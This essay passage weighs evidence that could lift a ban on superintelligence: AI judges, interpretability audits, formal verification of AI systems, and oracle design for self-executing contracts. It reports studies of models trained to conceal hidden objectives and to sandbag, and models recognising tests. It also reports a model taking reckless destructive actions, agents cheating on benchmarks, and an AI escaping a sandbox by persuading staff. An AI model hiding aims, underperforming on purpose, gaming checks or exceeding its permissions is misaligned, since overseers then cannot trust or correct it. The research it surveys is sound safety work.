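The regress can stop if people establish the judge's reliability without relying on an AI's word, most obviously by testing it on cases with known answers. To be 95% confident that a judge errs less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 independent cases without a single error. They could draw that many cases from computer code, but there are no past decisions to permit superintelligence. They would have to assume that the judge's performance on other cases carries over, and that it behaves the same way when its verdict has real consequences.

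One reply is to use narrow judges. A program that only adds up reported training compute doesn't need goals or power over anything, and people can test it thoroughly. But it can't evaluate a safety case. Somebody would still have to make the most important decision, which is what all the narrow findings mean together.

A more capable AI could be used only to raise objections to a safety case, with its approval counting for nothing. If DeepSeek-R1 objects that the drug pump's safety case lacks evidence about overdoses, people can check the case themselves without trusting the model. This is probably the safest use of an AI judge in a ban. But if the AI raises no objections, people can't check in the same way whether the case is sound or the AI missed a flaw.

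Several judges can catch each other's errors only if they err independently, as with repeated audits. Three independent judges who are each wrong 5% of the time would produce a wrong majority only about 0.7% of the time. In work by Bosse and colleagues, two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a differently instructed third agent on 100 or more. Changing the instructions therefore made the opinions somewhat more independent, though all three agents ran on the same model and rarely cancelled questions. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among models from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The members' accuracy mattered more than the variety of families.

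The last safeguard is human confirmation. It is slow, as the four person-months spent on DeepMind's case show, and experts disagree. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest human marks for the same answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average. Reviewers may also defer to a confident AI, so they should write down their own view before they see its verdict. If they then disagree with each other, the ban should probably stay in place until they find out why.

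## Experiments on what interpretability can certify

A judge who reads a safety case depends on what the developer put in it. Part (a) of the sample clause requires evidence from inside the model, through an audit method that finds at least 95 of 100 planted defects, because behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour elsewhere. A model may do well only because the testers never created the situation in which it would misbehave. Models can also often recognise a test, as Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, its published account of the model's abilities and risks.

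Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares checking a model for deceit by talking to it with finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He hopes interpretability will provide something like a brain scan, which would reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power regardless of the model's answers.

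### What the methods produce

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before choosing the next word. The main interpretability methods translate activations into something people can use.

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers record a model's activations while it processes labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high for one group and low for the other. The probe gives each new answer a single score. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really boring" but work. However, a probe detects only the kind of thing its examples contained, so it is a poor way to discover unexpected defects.

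Sparse autoencoders are better suited to open-ended searches. A network stores more concepts than it has neurons, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. People or another AI label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it. The output is a list of labels with a strength for each. Researchers can check a label by turning the feature up. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Amodei reports that researchers found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the features found covered at most about 3% of the model's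 concepts.

Circuit tracing tracks how features affect each other. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". The method produces a diagram of the steps behind one answer. By 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

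An auditor has to use scores, labels and diagrams to reach a conclusion such as "this model secretly favours one country". Several experiments have measured how often auditors do this correctly.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team gives a model a defect and other teams try to identify it without being told what it is. In an early example from 2025, Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Amodei adds that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. The result was encouraging, but a test with four teams and one model gives little evidence of how often audits succeed. Even if each team counted as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from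 19% to 99%.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the copies learnt their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each copy 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

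With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by using a second AI to write many varied pieces of text for the model to continue. Interpretability tools raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the investigator slightly worse on average on models with the stronger training against confession.

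The investigator struggled partly because it didn't follow up on good clues. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to input and output formats in competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one would probably make better use of the same tools.

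Newer tools may also be easier to use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model learns to describe activations in sentences, and another learns to reconstruct them from the description. A description that leaves out too much gives a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. AI investigators with this tool beat the baselines at identifying what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model. But the training doesn't directly reward accuracy, so a fluent description may still be false.

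Human auditors did badly in a harder contest at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of three or four people which of five models were hiding some of their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three that weren't. After another 80 person-hours, in which they were allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, while coin flips would average two and a half. The training restored full performance in both models that were hiding abilities, so the auditors could remove sandbagging more reliably than they could detect it.

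The false accusations reveal a gap in the sample clause. It counts only the planted defects that an audit finds, so an auditor who reported every imaginable defect would pass. The clause should also require audits of models with no planted defects, and limit how many of those the auditors may report as defective.

### What 95 out of 100 establishes

If an audit finds 95 of 100 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run detection rate is about 89% to 98%, so the method could miss as many as one planted defect in nine or as few as one in fifty. Current tools would struggle to find that many. With the best tool and the easiest type of model in AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs. If it found each of 100 defects independently at that rate, it would find at least 95 about once in 180 attempts.

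The detection rate for planted defects isn't enough to estimate how many real defects remain, because real defects may be harder to find. Suppose the audit finds 95 of 100 planted defects and 19 real ones. If real defects are as likely to be found as planted ones, there were about 19 ÷ 0.95 = 20, and about one remains. If they are half as likely to be found, there were about 40, and about 21 remain.

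Testers can also run the model many times and count its failures. If it fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

After a hundred trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need 3 million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, they need about 4.7 million.

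A computer can run 3 million short conversations, but that many human audits would be infeasible. The first round of the UK AISI contest took 32 person-hours per model, so 3 million audits at that pace would require a year's work from about 48,000 people, at 2,000 hours each. A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high, since a system that makes a billion decisions a year could still fail 1,000 times.

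The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3 million conversations are variations on 1,000 scenarios, with 3,000 of each, and that results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula for grouped samples gives the equivalent number of independent trials:

3,000,000 ÷ (1 + 2,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10,000

The bound then rises from one in a million to about three in 10,000. And no number of trials can cover a situation that testers can't safely create, such as giving the model real control of a country's weapons. A formal proof is attractive largely because it would not depend on sampling.

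### Planted and natural defects

The calculations for part (a) are useful only if planted defects resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted defects may be too easy to find. They added each behaviour with a little extra training at the end, and earlier research suggests that such training changes only a small, readable part of a network. A harmful tendency that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network.

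The investigator's success also depended heavily on how a behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Nobody knows which type a natural defect would resemble. The investigator also knew there was something to find, whereas auditors of a real model have to decide when to stop looking.

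Natural defects could be easier to find than planted ones in some respects. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to hide abilities, and they note that models that learned to do this by accident might be easier to catch. A model that reasoned about its strategy might reveal it, or might adapt to the investigation. Planted and natural defects would differ further if developers optimised against the audit.

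Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden aim, and an audit correctly clears 90% of models without one. If the audit catches 95% of hidden aims, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden aim to about 5%. If it catches only 22% of natural hidden aims, the detection rate for AuditBench's hardest models, a clean result lowers the probability only to 46%.

Auditors could test their methods on natural defects that were found by other means. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has investigated real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Regulators could give auditors a model from before such an incident and see whether they would have predicted it. This would be a much more realistic test, but there are probably far fewer than 100 suitable incidents.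 The test would also include only defects that somebody eventually noticed, and unnoticed defects may be harder to find.

### What developers do with the results

Developers already use interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence when they assess models for release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the tool's explanations with independent methods. The Mythos 5 system card reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive. Behaviour alone might not have shown whether the actions were honest mistakes.

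A developer may release a model despite a worrying result. In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 behaved more deceptively when they altered part of its internal state. The company called this moderately concerning and released the model. That may have been reasonable, but it required judging how much the finding mattered, and the sample clause doesn't allow for such a judgement.

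One of the newer methods gives results that are fairly easy to read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does:

1. They make a small change to the activations at one layer and calculate how it affects the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text.
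2. They average these effects over 1,000 varied texts, to separate the model's general dispositions from the details of one text.
3. They apply the average to the activations they want to understand, which gives a ranked list of words.

The list included "secretly" and "trick" for a model that tended to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" for one trained to exploit biases in the models that scored it. Words like these are a good reason to investigate, but their absence is much weaker evidence of safety. The basic method detects only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of one), and most of what a model represents lies outside the part the method reads.

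*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. One concern is that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

AI can also help repair known faults in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults that small open models already had, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The agents proposed training methods, tested them and used benchmark scores to improve them. For every fault, the best method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while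 human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly re-running the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

People could already measure these faults, and benchmarks and behavioural audits showed that the repairs had worked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault has no benchmark. An undiscovered hidden aim has no benchmark, so faster repairs would not solve the problem of detecting it. UK AISI also warns that automated research on questions that are hard to check will contain systematic errors nobody detects, and that people could combine even correct results into overconfident safety assessments.

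### Whether reliable detection is in sight

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He would also bet strongly that within five to ten years there would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, though he worried that such AI might arrive first. He thought it was too early for governments to mandate these diagnoses, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. Part (a) of the sample clause has the same problem, and a judge would find it hard to apply the words "reliably" and "most" in Anthropic's goal.

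The results published by the end of 2026 seem well short of that goal. AuditBench's best tool succeeded 58% of the time on planted behaviours, and it wasn't an interpretability tool. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, which has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The change should help people find particular faults in current models, but certifying that a model has no serious fault probably requires something closer to a full understanding of its mechanisms.

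*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence without a major breakthrough. Nanda, who once believed interpretability was a realistic path to such safeguards, suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He notes that interpretability tools have built-in errors and that networks mix concepts together, and he doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He allows that large numbers of AIs doing research might change this. In the meantime, he would combine interpretability with other imperfect methods, because its errors are likely to differ from theirs.

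Commenters on his post discussed how anyone could show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism. One suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most about 20–50% of the tiny parts they describe, and that something harmful could hide inside a part people thought they understood. The suggestion is good in principle, but it requires a level of understanding that nobody has demonstrated.

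In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported that neurons are much more readable than most researchers had believed, which gave optimists some support. From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, Mowshowitz considers this important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon. If the result holds up, it weakens Nanda's point about mixed concepts. Readable neurons would not by themselves reveal a deceptive plan, though, because the plan might consist of many neurons each doing something ordinary.

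Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability can become, and both want developers to use it now. A ban could fit either view if it treated audits like an AI judge's objections to a safety case. An audit that found a hidden aim would keep the ban in place, but one that found nothing would be only weak evidence of safety. Regulators would then not need to know how often audits detect natural defects, but developers would need other evidence that the system was safe.

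## What formal verification can and cannot prove about AI

Part (b) of the sample clause requires a machine-checked proof that the system meets a stated safety specification. Unlike an audit, a valid proof covers every case the specification describes, including ones no tester would think of.

It would also make the judge's job much easier. Finding a proof can take years, but checking it only means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this. The judge wouldn't need to understand AI, and the proof could come from a rival government or an untrustworthy AI, because the checker rejects a wrong proof whoever supplies it. That avoids most of the regress in which one AI judge has to certify another. David Dalrymple adds, in an interview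 published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025), that such a checker is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests.

Governments that distrust each other could each run their own copy of the proof checker. This would settle whether a theorem is true, but they could still disagree about whether it was the right theorem to prove.

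### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what people are unsure about.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, either with certainty or with a limit on the probability of failure.

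They grade each component. Specifications, for example, range from the intuitions of a panel of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. The AI can remain a black box if a verifier approves each output before it takes effect.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Without proofs, people might build an AGI that turns out to be safe, but they couldn't be extremely confident of that beforehand. Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs throughout the infrastructure, so that chips would run only certified programs and DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety.

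If a guarantee means a proof, their claim is nearly true by definition. It is harder to determine whether anyone can prove the properties that matter.

### A proof about two neurons

Suppose a very small neural network controls a drug pump. It receives a sensor reading x between 0 and 1 and sets a dose rate y in millilitres per hour:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 for any x from 0 to 1. Nobody can test every number in that range, but a proof can cover them all:

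1. Since x lies between 0 and 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1. So h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1.
2. Adding these limits gives y ≤ 2, which isn't good enough. The limit is loose because the two neurons never reach 1 at the same time.
3. Split the range at 0.5. In the lower half, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. In the upper half, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so again y ≤ 1.
4. The two halves cover the whole range, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

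A checker only has to redo the arithmetic and confirm that the halves cover the range. The hard part is choosing the splits. A network with 300 neurons of this kind could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Good tools rule out most of them without examining each one.

The proof has two gaps. If a faulty sensor reports 1.3, the pump delivers 1.6 millilitres per hour. The proof also does not show that 1.5 millilitres per hour is safe for a particular patient.

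### How large the verified systems are

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. It had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers completed the original proof in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 held up when hired attackers tried to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. But formal proof has historically scaled poorly to larger systems.

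The best evidence for neural networks comes from an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 3,373 main problems, many of which involve checking whether tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. The winning tool solved 3,164 of them, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

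The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The two that most resembled language models in design were vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and about 9 million times as many as the larger transformer.

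Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to withstand relatively large changes to its input, was right 57% of the time, and the leading tool could certify its answer for only 35% of images. Across six such classifiers, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, even with over 16 minutes for each.

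These tools are also far from the small, trusted checker that makes proofs attractive. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers listed as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. One gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, but for now a judge would have to trust the tool. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so a system very close to the limit might pass verification but still exceed the limit when it runs.

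ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does, a requirement that resembles an unlock condition. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to general verification tools because ordinary frontier models were improving quickly. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and in late 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its published plan consists mostly of aims. Neither the programme nor the competition has produced a safety proof for a frontier model.

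### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that such a proof is impossible in principle, citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program would ever send the message "launch". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then sends "launch". The new program would send the message exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

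The theorem rules out a universal procedure that accepts any AI system and always returns a correct yes or no, but it allows proofs about particular programs and procedures that sometimes answer "not proved". A ban could use such a procedure by keeping every unproved system forbidden, though this would needlessly delay some safe ones. The theorem also doesn't prevent engineers from designing systems so that proofs are possible. A single pass through a neural network, as in the pump example, always finishes, so the obstacle there is the amount of computation required.

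Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* lists incomputability as one of five reasons why complete control of advanced AI is unattainable. Complete control, as Haider uses the term, requires people to predict everything the AI does, but a ban could require much less. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the intuition that nobody will be able to prove anything significant about extremely complex systems. That may be true of a system's intentions. But a proof that an operating system blocks a program's access to a file can hold however complex the program is, because the proof is about the operating system.

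### From the model to the world

*On Controllability of AI* also quotes Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" AGI is feasible. One of his reasons is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories (an ontological shift).

Engineers raise a more ordinary objection, that proofs apply to symbols rather than physical systems. NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 using a computer whose logic engineers had checked with a formal tool. The check didn't cover the physical landing or defects in the computer's transistors. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk.

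The gap is much wider in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Critics point out that predicting what a new virus does to people could require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

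Defenders of verification have several replies. One is that formal methods remained rare because proofs were expensive, and AI is making them cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. It can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will behave safely with probability at least:

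(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of error (ε), the assurance is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million, even if the proof is flawless. Somebody also has to estimate ε from observation.

Their boldest reply is that an AI able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This seems weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. People might also be unable to audit the AI's world model.

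The critics are more convincing about novel viruses and human society. The defenders' case is stronger for narrow tasks, such as making a DNA synthesiser that provably refuses certain known pathogens, because its software can compare a sequence with a list without predicting how the sequence would affect people.

### Writing "no serious harm" as a formula

Even a perfect world model would leave the problem of stating what the AI must avoid. Ammann mentions specifications that compare an outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For example, a rule might require that for every action a:

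P(serious harm | a) ≤ P(serious harm | no action) + 0.000001

Both sides of this formula have a problem. An AI that runs a power grid would cause a blackout by doing nothing, so almost any action would pass. "Serious harm" also has no agreed mathematical definition. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases. They also warn that measurable substitutes for harm are open to Goodhart effects, in which optimizing a measure makes it less reliable.

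Drafters could train a neural network to recognise harm and refer to that network in the formula. The theorem would then show only that the AI never does anything the network classifies as harmful, and the judge would again depend on a model that nobody had verified.

One of the competition's benchmarks shows how much of an intention a formula can leave out. It concerns chatbots that should admit they aren't human when asked, and avoid giving harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists. To prepare a problem, researchers paraphrase a sentence, find the smallest box of numbers that contains all the paraphrases, and check whether the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. A proof doesn't cover paraphrases outside the box, or what the chatbot says next.

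### AI-written proofs

In 2026, AI agents became much better at writing proofs. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), verified software had stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, and general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now write them better than systems built for the task. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many Claude Code agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. They produced 1.6 million lines in the proof language Rocq, about eight times the length of the original seL4 proof. Nobody has to read these lines if Rocq accepts the proofs and people agree with the statement of the main theorem.

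AI also helps build verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code to write a new tool in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems with no answers listed as incorrect.

AI reduces the work of proving but doesn't eliminate it, and the work of specifying remains. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software projects, GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but it often failed to complete a project. If a project had 30 specifications and GPT-5.5 satisfied each independently at that rate, it would satisfy all 30 less than 2% of the time. These projects are also conventional programs, whose structure people can understand, and writing proofs faster doesn't provide an equivalent structure for a frontier model.

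Drafting specifications is also getting easier. *Specula* (2026) uses AI agents to write formal specifications of existing system code, and reports that the method can be reliable even though the agents are often unreliable. These specifications can be compared with the code they describe, but no similar reference exists for a definition of safe superintelligence.

Proofs can miss errors even when a published standard defines what the software must do. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One calculation of encryption keys had elements in the wrong order, which violated the standard, but the proof passed because the formal specification didn't include the required order. Standard test cases, trials with other software and human review caught the errors that the proofs missed. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026)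 urges special care before letting AI write both the specifications and the proofs. An AI that controls both can make its task easier by proving something weaker than people wanted.

Checking whether a specification means what people intended is increasingly the hard part of formal verification. For a ban, regulators would have to do that work, which a proof checker can't do for them.

### Which proofs could trigger a lifting now

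As written, part (b) is too easy to satisfy. A developer could specify that the system never writes more than a million words in one answer, prove it, and meet the requirement. Regulators would have to choose the specification before anyone applied. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the proof applies to the software actually running in the data centre.

Some useful specifications are within reach, or nearly so:

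| Specification | Feasible now? | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in a sealed environment can reach only listed files and connections | Yes, for small operating-system kernels | An AI can't get out through flaws in the verified software |
| An AI chip stops working unless it receives a fresh permit | Partly; the logic is provable, but tampering needs physical tests | Regulators can halt the chip if the hardware is intact |
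| A DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list | Yes, for the comparison software | Protection against listed pathogens, but not new ones |
| Small input changes don't alter a network's answer | Yes, for many small networks | One component is reliable within the tested range |
| A frontier model never deceives people or causes serious harm | No | The safety that the clause is meant to secure |

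The sealed environment also avoids a problem with the clause, which requires a proof about a model that nobody is allowed to train yet. A proof about the environment applies to every program that could run inside it, so engineers could complete the proof before the larger model existed.

This proof would still leave serious dangers. An AI could persuade a staff member to carry information out, or give harmful advice through an approved connection. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs covered only by assumption.

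A proof of this kind could reasonably support a limited permission, such as running a somewhat larger model in a verified environment for three months. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for a fixed period and shutting them down unless they pass verification again. A fixed period would keep n small in the formula above, and the permission would expire without anyone re-imposing the ban. Public release would need evidence about the model itself, which no available proof provides.

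## What self-executing contracts show about judging outside facts

Unlike a proof checker, a judge applying the rest of the sample clause would need facts about the outside world. Someone has to report how many planted defects the auditors found and whether five years have passed without a serious incident. If the ban lifts automatically, whoever makes that report effectively decides whether it ends. No technology ban works this way yet, but some financial contracts do, and people have made a lot of money by influencing what those contracts treat as true.

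### Paying out if it rains

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can alter it. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert wants to insure against rain:

1. The organiser pays $1,000 into the contract, and an investor pays in $9,000.
2. The program locks up the $10,000 until the day after the concert.
3. If at least 5 millimetres of rain fell, the program sends all the money to the organiser. Otherwise it sends it all to the investor.

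Neither party can back out or refuse to pay. But the program can't find out whether it rained. Every computer in the network runs the program separately and has to get the same result. As *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains, the results could differ if each computer looked up the weather at a slightly different time.

The rainfall figure therefore has to come from an oracle, a person or service that writes outside facts onto the blockchain. *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (2023), a history of the idea, quotes the early Bitcoin developer Gavin Andresen, who called this "cheating" but added that all the really interesting contracts he could think of needed outside data.

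The oracle problem is that the network checks the payment but not the fact that triggers it. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) points out that an oracle can insert arbitrary data without anyone else's agreement, and that even an honest oracle will pass on data that are wrong at the source. Whoever controls the rainfall report can therefore decide who gets the $10,000. The people who know the facts best also often have a stake in the outcome. *Infochain* (2019) gives the example of a contract that pays customers when a web service is slow. If customers supply the measurements, they gain by always reporting that it was slow.

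### Three ways to report a fact

The simplest oracle is a single feed. The rain contract could name the national weather service and accept whatever it publishes. This is cheap and leaves little to argue about. It works as long as nobody bribes, hacks or misleads the weather service. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, mentions that the Associated Press has experimented with publishing US election results this way. An AI enforcer that judged by itself whether the unlock condition was met would also be a single feed.

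A second design takes the median of many reports. If five reporters submit 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2 and 900 millimetres of rain, the average is about 183, but the median is 4.1. One false report has almost no effect, so an attacker has to control three of the five reporters. This protection disappears if all five read the same rain gauge, because the attacker can change every report by pouring water into it.

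The third design lets a claim stand unless somebody challenges it. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, settles many of its markets through an oracle of this kind called UMA. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe the procedure:

1. Someone claims that an event did or didn't happen, and puts down a deposit.
2. Other people have a fixed period in which to challenge the claim. If nobody does, the claim becomes final and the contract pays out.
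3. If the dispute continues, people who own UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer. Someone with more tokens has more votes.

Voters in the minority pay a penalty, which is meant to encourage honesty by giving people a reason to vote with the majority. Voting with the majority usually means voting honestly, because the truth is the obvious answer for strangers to agree on. However, *SoK* warns that voters may be afraid to support the truth if they see large token holders backing a wrong answer early in the vote. It recommends secret ballots and larger panels on appeal.

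### What it costs to corrupt a report

An oracle is secure against attackers who want money only if corrupting the report costs more than they would gain. For a claim backed by a deposit, let G be the gain from a false claim, D the deposit, and c the probability that somebody challenges the claim and wins. The attacker's expected profit is:

(1 − c) × G − c × D

A false claim has a negative expected payoff only if c, the probability that challengers defeat it, is greater than G / (G + D), where G is the gain if the claim succeeds and D is the deposit lost if it fails. If the gain is $1 million and the deposit is $1,000, challengers have to defeat false claims more than 99.9% of the time. If they succeed only 95% of the time, the deposit has to be about $53,000. A deposit that large would also discourage honest people from making claims.

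The cost of corrupting a vote depends on the price of the voting tokens. Suppose that 20 million tokens take part, each worth $2, and that a claim needs 65% of them to pass. An attacker with no allies has to buy 13 million tokens for $26 million, ignoring the rise in price that such a large purchase would cause. If the scandal halves the price and the attacker then sells the tokens, the attack costs $13 million. It would be profitable only on a market where the attacker stands to gain more than that.

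Once the price falls to $1, a second attacker can buy the same 13 million tokens for $13 million. If the price halves again, that attacker loses only $6.5 million, so even the $7 million market becomes worth attacking. *SoK* describes how each successful attack could make the next one cheaper in this way.

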